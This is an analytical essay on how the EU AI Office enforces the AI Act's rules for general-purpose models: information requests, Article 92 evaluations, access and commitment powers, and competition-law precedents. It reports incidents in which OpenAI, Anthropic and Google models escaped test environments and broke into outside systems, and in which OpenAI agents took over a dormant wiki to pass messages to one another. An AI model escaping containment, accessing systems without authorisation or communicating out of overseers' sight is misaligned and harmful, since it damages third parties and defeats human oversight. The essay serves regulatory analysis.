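The first requests went out on 24 August 2026, although news reports give several dates. Mätzler, whose firm Prighter represents model providers in the EU, gives the 24 August date. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the letters had already gone out, which rules out anything later. The later dates are when the requests were announced. Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn the following weekend, and the Commission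 confirmed them on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received letters, but the Commission did not name them. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The safety questions covered how companies protect their models against security threats, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Virkkunen later said the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

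Companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler takes the letters as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their paperwork in order, after a year of "very cooperative" supervision. The Commission also pressed companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

The August letters went to so many companies that they were closer to a survey than a sign that the Commission suspected any one of them. This was sensible for an office that needed comparable answers from the whole industry. Outsiders cannot judge how well it worked, because the Commission has published neither the letters nor the replies. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), which follows the Commission's requests to X under the Digital Services Act, likewise describes enforcement as "substantially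 opaque" because so few of the legal documents are public.

### The July incidents

By the time the letters went out, the Commission had a more specific reason for concern. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, also during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic had meant to keep separate from real systems.

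Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said the next day that both companies had told them about the incidents before the public found out. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, has complained that the EU learned of one incident from a company blog.

The officials are the better source on the July incidents because they work for the institution that received the briefings, but they did not say how long before publication the companies had called. A briefing the evening before a blog post would fit their statement but would not have helped the Office much. Other incidents also support Benifei's broader worry. Soares reported that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left their testing environment and interacted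 with RubyGems, a public software library.

In another case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, written about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. The Commission then said it had received an incident report from the company but refused to say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay".

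OpenAI can argue that the Code of Practice did not require it to report the incident. The Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of AI-written posts fits neither category well. OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for disclosing such events. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that the law should require companies to make incidents public.

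### The questions in autumn

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the July incidents. The Office considered them insufficient and sent requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October. In a speech in Dublin that day, Virkkunen described requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The August letters covered the same topics, so some of the October coverage probably describes the first round.

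The later questions were more specific. The Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised these questions in late November from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur.

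The question about the number of incidents is the most useful. A company has to report serious incidents on its own initiative, but it can later argue that it did not think an event was serious enough to report. If the Commission has asked for every incident in which a model left its testing environment, it can fine the company for an incomplete answer when one is left out, without first proving that the event was serious.

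Both companies replied within a few months. In early December, a spokesperson said that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. So far, only the Commission and the companies can say whether the answers are complete.

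### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Any case about the July incidents will probably involve a dispute over the AI Act's scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

Article 2(8) has a seemingly broad exemption for research, testing and development work on a model before a company places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains a similar exclusion. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the legislators never imagined that agents would escape from tests, and that treating an escape as a release is "a bit of a stretch".

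The Commission has two answers. The first is that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training, until the model is retired. Several provisions support this. Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from a model's development, and providers must notify the Commission of their most advanced models while still training them. According to a recital in the Act's preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. However, the same recital repeats the exemption for research before release, which weakens this argument.

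The other answer came from an unnamed Commission official, who told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a good argument for having a law that covers such escapes, but a weaker one for reading the Act as covering them. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. An escaped model can affect a market without anyone having placed it there. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but this adds little support for the broader reading, because the Act defines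 such testing as a deliberate, temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

The Commission's argument about the whole life of a model is stronger, at least in some cases. Under its guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run counts as a single model. If the version that escaped came from the same run as a product already on sale in the EU, the Commission can argue that the model was on the market and the exemption had ended. If it came from a new run that had not led to a product, the companies have the better case. The AI Office therefore needs to find out which model each company was testing and what else the company had built from the same training run.

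Timing is also a problem, because the incidents took place before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026. The Commission would have a stronger case over a failure that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company never corrected or a report that it still had not filed. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

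The dispute matters less for the requests themselves, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, and how they contain a model during tests is relevant to whether they manage their products' risks properly. Either company could have refused to answer on the ground that the Act does not cover testing. But if a court disagreed, the company would have risked a fine for the refusal on top of any fine for the incident, and neither took that risk.

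The question will remain after these two cases end. In September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had also entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

### Learning what to ask

To send a useful request, the Commission must know roughly what it is looking for, and providers have little reason to volunteer embarrassing facts. People inside the company may be more forthcoming. When its powers began, the AI Office opened a Whistleblower Tool for people who work with model providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office promises to keep what they send confidential.

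The AI Act extends the EU's rules against retaliation to people who report breaches of the Act. Those rules may do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco, where much of the relevant work takes place, because American law normally governs an American employer's decision to dismiss an American employee. For engineers there, confidentiality probably matters more than the legal protection.

Companies that build products on a model have their own channel for complaints under *Article 89, EU AI Act*. A complaint must identify the model's provider, describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why the company believes the provider has broken them. The Commission must hear the complainant before closing any proceedings that result from the complaint. These companies notice when a model behaves differently after an update, but they usually can't see how the provider tested it.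 Many will also hesitate to complain because their own products depend on the provider.

Other people have a less obvious way to complain. The AI Office's general Complaint Tool covers the AI systems that the Office supervises, but not the models underlying them. If a model entered a company's network, the company could write to the Office, but it would have a formal right to complain about the model's provider only if it also built products on that provider's model.

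The 60 experts on the scientific panel can also send the Office a formal alert under Article 90 if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel cannot demand documents itself, but it can ask the Commission to request them on its behalf if it justifies the request and shows that it needs the information for its work.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that panel members warned that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. The warning about unreported incidents is an informed suspicion rather than a count, but the wiki case gives it some weight because outside researchers found the activity before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it.

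None of these sources lets the Office check a provider's technical claims for itself. According to Uuk, several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders in November, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

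## Testing the model itself

The AI Office can check a provider's claims by testing the model under Article 92 of the AI Act. The provider must give officials or outside experts the technical access they need, but unlike in a competition case, they have no right to search its offices. The Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026, so nobody outside the Commission can yet judge how well the power works.

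### The grounds for an evaluation

The current text of Article 92, as reproduced by the European Commission, allows the AI Office to test general-purpose models on two grounds. It may test any such model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

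The choice of ground matters if a provider resists. When the Office is checking compliance, the provider can argue that the Office should have asked for another document before asking for the model. An investigation of systemic risk has no such condition, and the words "in particular" mean that the Office need not wait for an alert, so it can immediately test the models that Article 55 covers. Citing both grounds whenever the facts support them would be sensible, in case a court rejects one.

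The Office must first consult the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, but it does not need its consent. Uuk reports that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March. Article 92 does not require a meeting, so the Office can presumably consult the members in writing. If it waited until March, an evaluation planned in December would start three months late.

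The Office may also invite the provider to a structured dialogue about its internal testing and safeguards. Outsiders often don't know which versions of a model exist or what tools the company's testers use, so the dialogue could help officials decide what to ask for. But the long talks over access to Claude Mythos give the Office good reason to set a time limit on it.

To get access, the Commission adopts a formal decision that states its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusal. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. Under the EU treaties, a challenge does not suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension, so the deadline normally still applies.

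### What the provider must open up

Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface, or API (the connection through which other software sends requests to a model), and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 specifies what this can include. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, internal access, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while a tester is using it. It may also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, or for more.

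These kinds of access serve different purposes. A tester using an ordinary API sees roughly what a customer sees. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. A tester who has the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, can retrain the model slightly to remove the refusals and then measure what it knows. Internal access may reveal more capable versions that the company uses but does not sell. Access to the hosting infrastructure would help testers determine whether a model can get out of the environment in which the company runs it, a question raised by the July incidents.

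Testers also need the model to handle requests quickly. Suppose an evaluation consists of 10,000 questions and the testers ask each one five times, because models do not always give the same answer. The 50,000 requests would take almost 35 days if the provider allowed one a minute, but less than nine hours if it allowed 100 a minute. The Commission can therefore set minimum requirements for the model's performance, its response time and the number of requests it handles. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

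The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the logs would learn the test questions and could train its next model to do well on them. It could also recognise the testers' requests and send them to a more cautious version of the model. Concern for its reputation may keep a provider from doing either, but an evaluation is worth little if its result depends on trusting the provider.

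### Who may carry out the tests

AI Office staff can run an evaluation themselves, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can choose these experts through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through the EU's public procurement procedures. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

An outside expert must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the one whose model is being tested. The Commission considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months and the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission. Each expert must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

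The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract does not automatically exclude an evaluator. A strict ban would have been a problem because few organisations know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those learned by working for the companies that build them. The drawback of this flexibility is that a provider unhappy with its results can object that the evaluator had a contract with a competitor.

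A provider that doubts an expert's independence or competence may send the Commission reasoned observations. The Commission may end the appointment on this ground only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. An objection does not pause the evaluation. The clause on ending an appointment mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4 of Article 3, when the right to submit them is in paragraph 5, but a court would almost certainly disregard the error.

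### What industry asked for

The Commission published a draft of these rules in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, objected to much of the draft. The final regulation met some of the association's requests, mostly on procedure.

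| What the industry asked for | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| Use APIs by preference and treat model access as a last resort | Did not rank the types of access, but access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Delete the reference to employee-level access | Kept it |
| Delete the power to have logging disabled | Kept it, to the extent necessary for the evaluation |
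| Let providers object formally to an expert | Allowed reasoned observations, with a high standard of proof |
| Make security checks on experts mandatory and require them to delete data | Must assess experts' security before appointing them; applies the Act's general data rules to them |
| Stop direct appointments from the scientific panel | Kept them |
| Consult providers on how to share real-time data | May invite their proposals but need not |
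| Give providers at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings | Raised the minimum from 14 to 21 days |

The association's most important legal argument is that the Commission went beyond the Act. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the law it is based on, and Article 92 does not mention weights, hosting infrastructure or employee-level access. A provider could refuse to provide one of these and ask the EU courts to strike the rule down.

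An objection to handing over weights would probably fail. Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the weights are the main part of the model. The Act also expressly includes source code, which companies guard closely too. It is less clear that access extends to hosting infrastructure, because the servers are not the model, and a request for everything employees can reach might well include material unrelated to the evaluation. CCIA Europe also cites Article 78 of the Act, which limits authorities to data that is strictly necessary for their work. The Commission can reduce the risk of a successful challenge by explaining in each decision why the testers need each item.

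The association has a fair point about logging and security. Companies use logs to detect intruders, and Article 55 requires them to protect their models against theft and attack. If someone stole a tester's password while logging was off, the provider might never know what the thief had done. CCIA Europe suggested that testers work in a controlled environment with logging on. The final wording leaves room for that, since the Commission can hardly call it necessary to switch off a log that the provider cannot read.

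The association also asked for stronger security rules for the Commission itself, but the regulation adds little to the Act's general duty to protect confidential data. This gap is more serious than most of the others, because anyone who obtained a copy of the weights could run the model without its safeguards. The Commission can avoid taking a copy by specifying in its decision that testers use the weights on the provider's own servers. This would make theft less likely while leaving the company in control of the machines.

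The objection to the scientific panel is weaker. Article 92 expressly says that the Commission may appoint experts from the panel, although CCIA Europe argues that the Act does not give the panel the task of evaluating models. A better reason for caution is that a panel member who helped write an alert about a model has already taken a position on it, so the provider would have an obvious complaint if the same person then ran the tests. The Commission can easily avoid this by choosing someone else from the 60-member panel.

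### When a provider refuses access

Failure to give access is a separate ground for a fine under Article 101, according to the European Commission's reproduction of the text. The Commission only has to show that it lawfully requested access and did not get it, not that the model is dangerous or that the company tested it badly.

A flat refusal would be the simplest case, but a company is more likely to offer less than the Commission asked for, such as an API with the usual filters or access for half the time. It could then claim that it had cooperated and that the remaining dispute was technical. The details of the access decision therefore matter a great deal. A shortfall is easy to prove if the decision specifies 100 requests a minute and the company provides ten, but the two sides could argue for months over whether access was "adequate".

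Even a successful fine would not give the testers access to the model. The Commission cannot fine a provider for each day it withholds access, and it has no technical means of opening the model itself. A company might rationally accept the fine if it expected the tests to reveal something worse.

A provider that refuses an evaluation under Article 92 may also prevent the Commission from requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk, because Article 93 allows such a request when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The Commission can still pursue an infringement of Article 55 using documents, incident reports and evidence from outside researchers. It should also adopt a new access decision if the first expires without result, since a second refusal would be harder to present as a misunderstanding.

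### No right to enter the building

The consolidated text of Articles 88 to 94 does not allow officials to enter a model provider's premises. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on product checks, but none of these articles gives the Commission that law's inspection powers. The implementing regulation's reference to hosting infrastructure does not authorise entry either, because it concerns technical access for an evaluation, and a court would expect the Act itself to state clearly any right to enter private premises.

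The AI Office does have such a right over the AI systems it supervises. These usually include a company's chatbot built on its own model, although the European Commission's *Article 75* lists exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union authorized officials to enter the business premises of the companies that provide these systems, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. National law may require a court's permission first.

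While governments were negotiating these rules, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the proposed inspection powers with those in competition law. The comparison holds for AI systems but not for the models inside them. Press reports have sometimes blurred this difference. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press story by McNeil (2026), said the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. That matches the inspection rules for AI systems, but Articles 88 to 94, which cover models, contain nothing similar.

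The Office might be able to inspect a company over its chatbot and use what it found against the model. Under the Omnibus, officials may use the information "only for the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules on models are part of the same regulation. A company would object that the Office had to state the subject and purpose of its visit in advance. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice annulled two inspection decisions because officials had been told about a separate suspicion before they began an earlier search. Evidence about a model would be easier to defend if the Office came across it during a real investigation of the chatbot than if it had arranged the visit to find it.

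The power to enter premises also applies only in the EU, and many of the largest developers train and test their models in the United States or China. Officials searching a sales office in Dublin would probably find contracts and emails but few safety test results.

### How competition inspectors deal with obstruction

In competition cases, Commission inspectors can arrive at a company's offices without warning, copy documents and seal rooms overnight. A company that obstructs them risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover, even if it never broke the competition rules.

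In May 2006, European Commission inspectors at the German energy company E.ON put the documents they had collected in a locked room and sealed the door. The next morning, the seal showed signs that someone had removed it. E.ON suggested that vibrations or a cleaning product might have caused this. The Commission rejected that explanation and fined the company €38 million in 2008. It did not need to prove that anyone had entered the room or taken a document, and the EU courts upheld the fine.

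In a more recent case, during a March 2023 inspection of the American company International Flavors and Fragrances, a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. After the inspectors noticed, the company admitted the deletion and helped recover the data. In June 2024 the Commission fined it €15.9 million, after halving the amount because of this cooperation.

The maximum fine for refusing access under the AI Act is 3% of turnover, three times the maximum for obstructing a competition inspection. But in both competition cases, the Commission discovered the obstruction because its officials were in the building. If an employee of a model provider deleted an embarrassing test result before answering the AI Office, no inspector would be there to notice, so the Office would have to rely on a whistleblower or on a discrepancy between the company's documents and the Office's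 own tests.

The AI Act's powers are still useful. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* points out that competition investigations are burdensome for companies even without on-site inspections. Direct access to a model also provides better evidence of what the model can do than any company document. But it provides much poorer evidence of what the company knew and when, which the Commission would need to establish to show that a provider had ignored a known danger.

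### Who would do the testing

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two AI Office units that supervise companies and examine the most advanced models employ 71 people. More than 30 companies received information requests in August, which leaves a little over two officials for each company, and those officials also have to deal with AI systems. The Office's total staff overstates its testing capacity, because other units promote research and the use of AI.

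Reports of new recruits conflict. McNeil wrote on 31 July that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office, who would begin monitoring AI companies. Politis writes that the Commission had advertised contract posts for the two units and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. Politis's account is more specific about where and when the new staff would work. A Commission official also counted 38 people already working on AI safety at the time, so McNeil may have confused existing staff with new ones. It is therefore uncertain whether 38 additional testers started work in August.

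If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 in these units. The same article put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with. At least two of the Office's staff had moved to the British institute that year. The Office has grown since then, but it still competes with the companies it supervises and with the British institute for the same few specialists.

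Outside help can make up part of the difference. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical assistance with AI safety, including evaluations of cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks. Contractors can save time by building tests before a dispute begins, but they must still meet the independence criteria if the Commission appoints them to evaluate a particular model. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. The Commission says his work will include model testing and evaluation.

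On 23 November the scientific panel was still discussing the scope of its first work on evaluations and on particular risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The same account says the panel had contributed questions to the information requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it mentions no evaluation of either company's models. Article 92 does not oblige the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way in private. ENISA's testing of Mythos 5 does not count as an Article 92 evaluation, because Anthropic gave ENISA access without any announced decision under that article.

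### Checking what providers declare

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the civil society groups behind the November open letter to EU leaders, wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they argued that the risks had changed sharply in 2026 because the newest models had gained dangerous hacking abilities and some AI systems had attacked European IT systems after their developers lost control of them.

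The letter's complaint about providers' self-declarations is largely justified. A provider estimates how much computing power it used, chooses and runs most of its own safety tests, and reports the results. It can therefore choose easy tests and still report the results accurately. The Code of Practice calls for signatories to involve independent evaluators in many cases, but the provider normally selects them.

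Article 92 is well suited to checking a provider's test results. If a provider reports that its model failed 95% of a set of hacking tasks, the Office can run the same tasks on the same version, then repeat them with better tools or more attempts. A much higher success rate would suggest that the provider's testing fell short of the state of the art. A fairly small team could do this for one risk and one model, so it is a realistic first evaluation.

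Claims about computing power are harder to check, because testing a finished model does not reveal how many operations went into training it. The Office would have to compare the provider's training records with the number of chips the provider used and how long they ran. It cannot use Article 91 to make a cloud company confirm those figures.

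## Accepting commitments and making them binding

When an evaluation or a provider's own answers point to a serious risk, the provider can offer commitments to address it. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission make those commitments legally binding and close the matter without proving an infringement. This can save years, but the Act does not list breaking a commitment among the grounds for a fine.

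### What a provider can offer

A provider offers commitments in a structured dialogue. A provider that wants to settle early can ask for one, but only the AI Office can open it. The rule on commitments covers only the Article 93 dialogue about measures, not the Article 92 dialogue about access. If a provider makes a good offer while discussing access, the Office should therefore formally open an Article 93 dialogue before the Commission accepts the offer.

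Article 93, as the European Commission reproduces it, also limits who can make an offer and what it can contain. The provider of a model with systemic risk must offer "mitigation measures" against such a risk at EU level. A promise to publish a better summary of training data would not qualify. Outside testing is a borderline case, because a test measures a risk without reducing it. The safest solution is to promise a safeguard and include testing in that promise.

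The Commission can accept commitments without evaluating the model first. A provider might therefore offer safeguards partly to avoid an evaluation. The Commission would usually do better to evaluate the model first, because otherwise it must rely on the provider's account of the size of the problem.

Christoph writes that the procedure closely resembles the one in EU competition law. However, it gives outsiders fewer safeguards. In competition cases, *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) requires the Commission to set out its concerns in a preliminary assessment, publish a summary of the proposed commitments and give third parties at least a month to comment. Article 93 requires none of these steps. The Commission could still consult independent researchers and companies that build on the model, who may spot a loophole that a small office has missed.

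### What the Commission gives up

When the Commission makes commitments binding, it may also declare that there are "no further grounds for action". This is the main attraction for the provider, which avoids a fine and a finding that it broke the law.

When the Commission accepts commitments, it loses the chance to establish what the law requires. In *Commitment issues*, Hinds and Eaton list clarification of the law among the benefits of a full infringement decision, along with punishment, deterrence and help for people who later sue for damages. Clarification is probably the greatest loss here because Article 55 is so general. If the first few cases all end in commitments, the industry will know what particular companies promised but not how much testing is enough. Hinds and Eaton also cite the view that authorities should reserve commitments for less serious cases. The AI Act does almost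 the opposite by allowing them only for systemic risks.

Commitments could still be useful in the dispute over the July incidents. In *Alrosa* (2010), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a company may commit to more than the Commission could have ordered. On that reasoning, OpenAI or Anthropic could promise to contain its models better during tests without conceding that the Act covers testing. The Commission would get the safeguards sooner, but it would face the same legal question with the next company.

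The Commission can limit what it gives up by declaring the case closed only for a named risk and a named model. A provider should not be able to use its commitments about cyber attacks as a defence in a case about biological weapons.

### Whether the Commission can fine a broken promise

Article 101, as reproduced by the European Commission, allows the Commission to fine a provider that infringes the Act's relevant provisions, fails to answer an information request properly, ignores a measure requested under Article 93 or refuses access to its model. It mentions commitments only as something the Commission must consider when setting the amount of a fine. A provider that breaks a binding commitment can therefore argue that the Commission has no power to fine it for the breach.

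The argument that a commitment is itself a "measure requested under Article 93", and so can be enforced with a fine, would probably fail. The EU courts have required a clear and unambiguous legal basis for penalties since the *Könecke* judgment of 1984, and a provider offers a commitment during a dialogue that takes place before the European Commission requests anything. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 gives the argument some support, because it refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", the paragraph on commitments. But the same sentence also mentions commitments separately from measures, and an implementing regulation cannot add a ground for a fine to the Act.

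The Commission could also argue that a provider that disobeys a decision under Article 93(3) has infringed one of the Act's "relevant provisions". Its best argument would be that a binding commitment has little effect if a provider can break it without consequence. However, Article 93(3) gives the Commission a power and does not impose a duty on providers. If disobeying any decision counted as infringing the Act, Article 101 would not need a separate ground for fining providers that refuse access to a model.

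Other laws make this argument even harder to sustain. The Digital Services Act, as reproduced by Prighter, lists broken commitments as a ground for a fine separate from infringements of its "relevant provisions". The Digital Markets Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also lists them separately. The Digital Omnibus added such a clause only for AI systems, not models. Whether the legislators left out models deliberately or by oversight, a court would be reluctant to add them.

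Fining the provider for breaching Article 55 is much safer. If a provider promised a safeguard because its model gave attackers serious help, and then never installed the safeguard, that would be good evidence that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. But the Commission would have to prove the infringement it had avoided proving when it accepted the promise. This route also fails if the promise went further than Article 55 requires, so the most ambitious commitments are the hardest to enforce.

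The text also clearly allows the Commission to turn the broken commitment into a formal request under Article 93 and fine the provider if it ignores that request. The drawback is that the provider gets another chance. If it complies at the last moment, it pays nothing for having ignored its commitment in the meantime, unless it also breached Article 55. A request for mitigation measures also requires an evaluation, which is another reason to carry one out before accepting commitments.

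Honest progress reporting is easier to enforce. If the Commission asks for each report through a formal information request, it can fine the provider for a false or incomplete answer. It still couldn't directly fine the provider for breaking its commitment, but the provider would risk a fine by hiding the breach.

### Reopening a closed case

Article 6 of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments, if the model's systemic risks change significantly, or if the measures turn out to be ineffective. The wording of the last ground is clumsy, but it most likely covers a provider that does everything it promised without solving the problem. In that situation, competition law allows reopening only if the facts have changed or the company supplied bad information. The extra ground is useful for AI models because a safeguard can stop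 working as soon as someone publishes a way around it.

Reopening a case returns the Commission to where it was before it accepted the commitments, possibly months later, and does not itself punish the provider. The rule also applies only to proceedings that the Commission had formally opened and then closed. If a provider made its offer before proceedings opened, the Commission would have to open them, and the provider might argue that the declaration of "no further grounds for action" still protected it. The Commission can prevent this argument by stating in its decision when the declaration ceases to apply.

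The Commission can also run out of time to impose a fine, because the five-year limitation period keeps running while commitments are in force. If a provider ends the conduct and makes commitments for five years, the Commission could lose its power to fine that conduct at about the time the commitments expire. A formal information request before then should prevent this, provided it is part of an investigation.

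### Microsoft's missing browser screen

Competition law does not have this gap, because the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking a binding commitment and add daily penalties until the company complies. Microsoft was the first company it fined for breaking such a commitment.

In December 2007 the Norwegian browser maker Opera complained that Microsoft tied its own browser, Internet Explorer, to Windows, which ran on about 90% of personal computers. The European Commission took the preliminary view that the tying was illegal. Microsoft disagreed but offered to show European users of Internet Explorer a "choice screen" with up to 12 browsers, five of them immediately visible and in random order. It amended the offer after competitors and others commented. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 16.12.2009* (2009) made the commitments binding for five years.

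The screen worked well at first. People had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by November 2010, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). Then Microsoft released Service Pack 1, an update to Windows 7. Microsoft (2012) explained that the engineers responsible did not realise they needed to adjust the program that decided which computers should receive the choice screen. The commitments expressly covered service packs, so their wording was not to blame.

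The Commission found that 15 million users in the EU did not see the screen between May 2011 and July 2012. Microsoft had initially estimated that roughly 28 million PCs were affected. The Commission's figure is better because it comes from the final decision, which followed an investigation.

Microsoft was responsible for monitoring its own compliance. In its annual report of December 2011, it told the Commission that it was complying, and the error came to light only after a third party complained in June 2012, according to Hinds and Eaton. The commitments suggested that Microsoft report how many users had received the screen, but not what share of eligible computers this represented. The total could therefore keep growing while millions of new computers went without the screen. Microsoft later estimated that about 90% of eligible PCs had received it. If Microsoft had been obliged to account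 for the other 10%, it would probably have found the error much earlier.

In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, about 1% of its turnover, for breaching its commitments. Microsoft argued that the breach was unintentional, but negligence was enough for a fine. The Commission gave Microsoft credit for cooperating, but not for repairing the error quickly or for offering to extend the commitments by 15 months. The Commission did not have to prove that tying the browser to Windows had been illegal. Under the AI Act's rules for models, it would have needed that proof to fine the company for the original conduct, and a company that repaired the error as fast as Microsoft did might well have paid nothing.

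Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, said that commitments must be "crystal clear and self-executing" and promised stricter monitoring, according to Out-Law News' *Regulator will be 'stricter' in monitoring commitments made to resolve competition concerns*. Microsoft accepted that its commitment was clear, so the failure was in monitoring. Alan Davis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told the same outlet that there had been a good case for an independent monitoring trustee. The case is stronger for AI models, because few people outside a company can tell whether it has switched on an internal safeguard, whereas any user or rival could notice a missing browser screen.

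Hinds and Eaton found only one breach among the 31 commitment decisions the Commission had adopted by July 2013. They attribute this to the threat of fines and reopened proceedings, and they may be partly right. But Microsoft's breach lasted over a year before the Commission learned of it, so others may have gone unreported.

### Commitments under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act follows the competition model. If a platform breaks a binding commitment, the Commission must adopt a non-compliance decision. It can also fine the platform up to 6% of its turnover and impose daily penalties until the platform complies.

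TikTok made the first commitments that the Commission accepted under this law. In April 2024 the company launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, whose rewards programme gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission feared that the programme was addictive, particularly for children, and opened proceedings on 22 April. TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal, and the Commission made these promises binding on 5 August. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published the terms in *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*. Anyone can check the withdrawal by opening the app. The promise not to circumvent it is harder to enforce, because TikTok and the Commission could disagree about how closely a new scheme resembles the old one.

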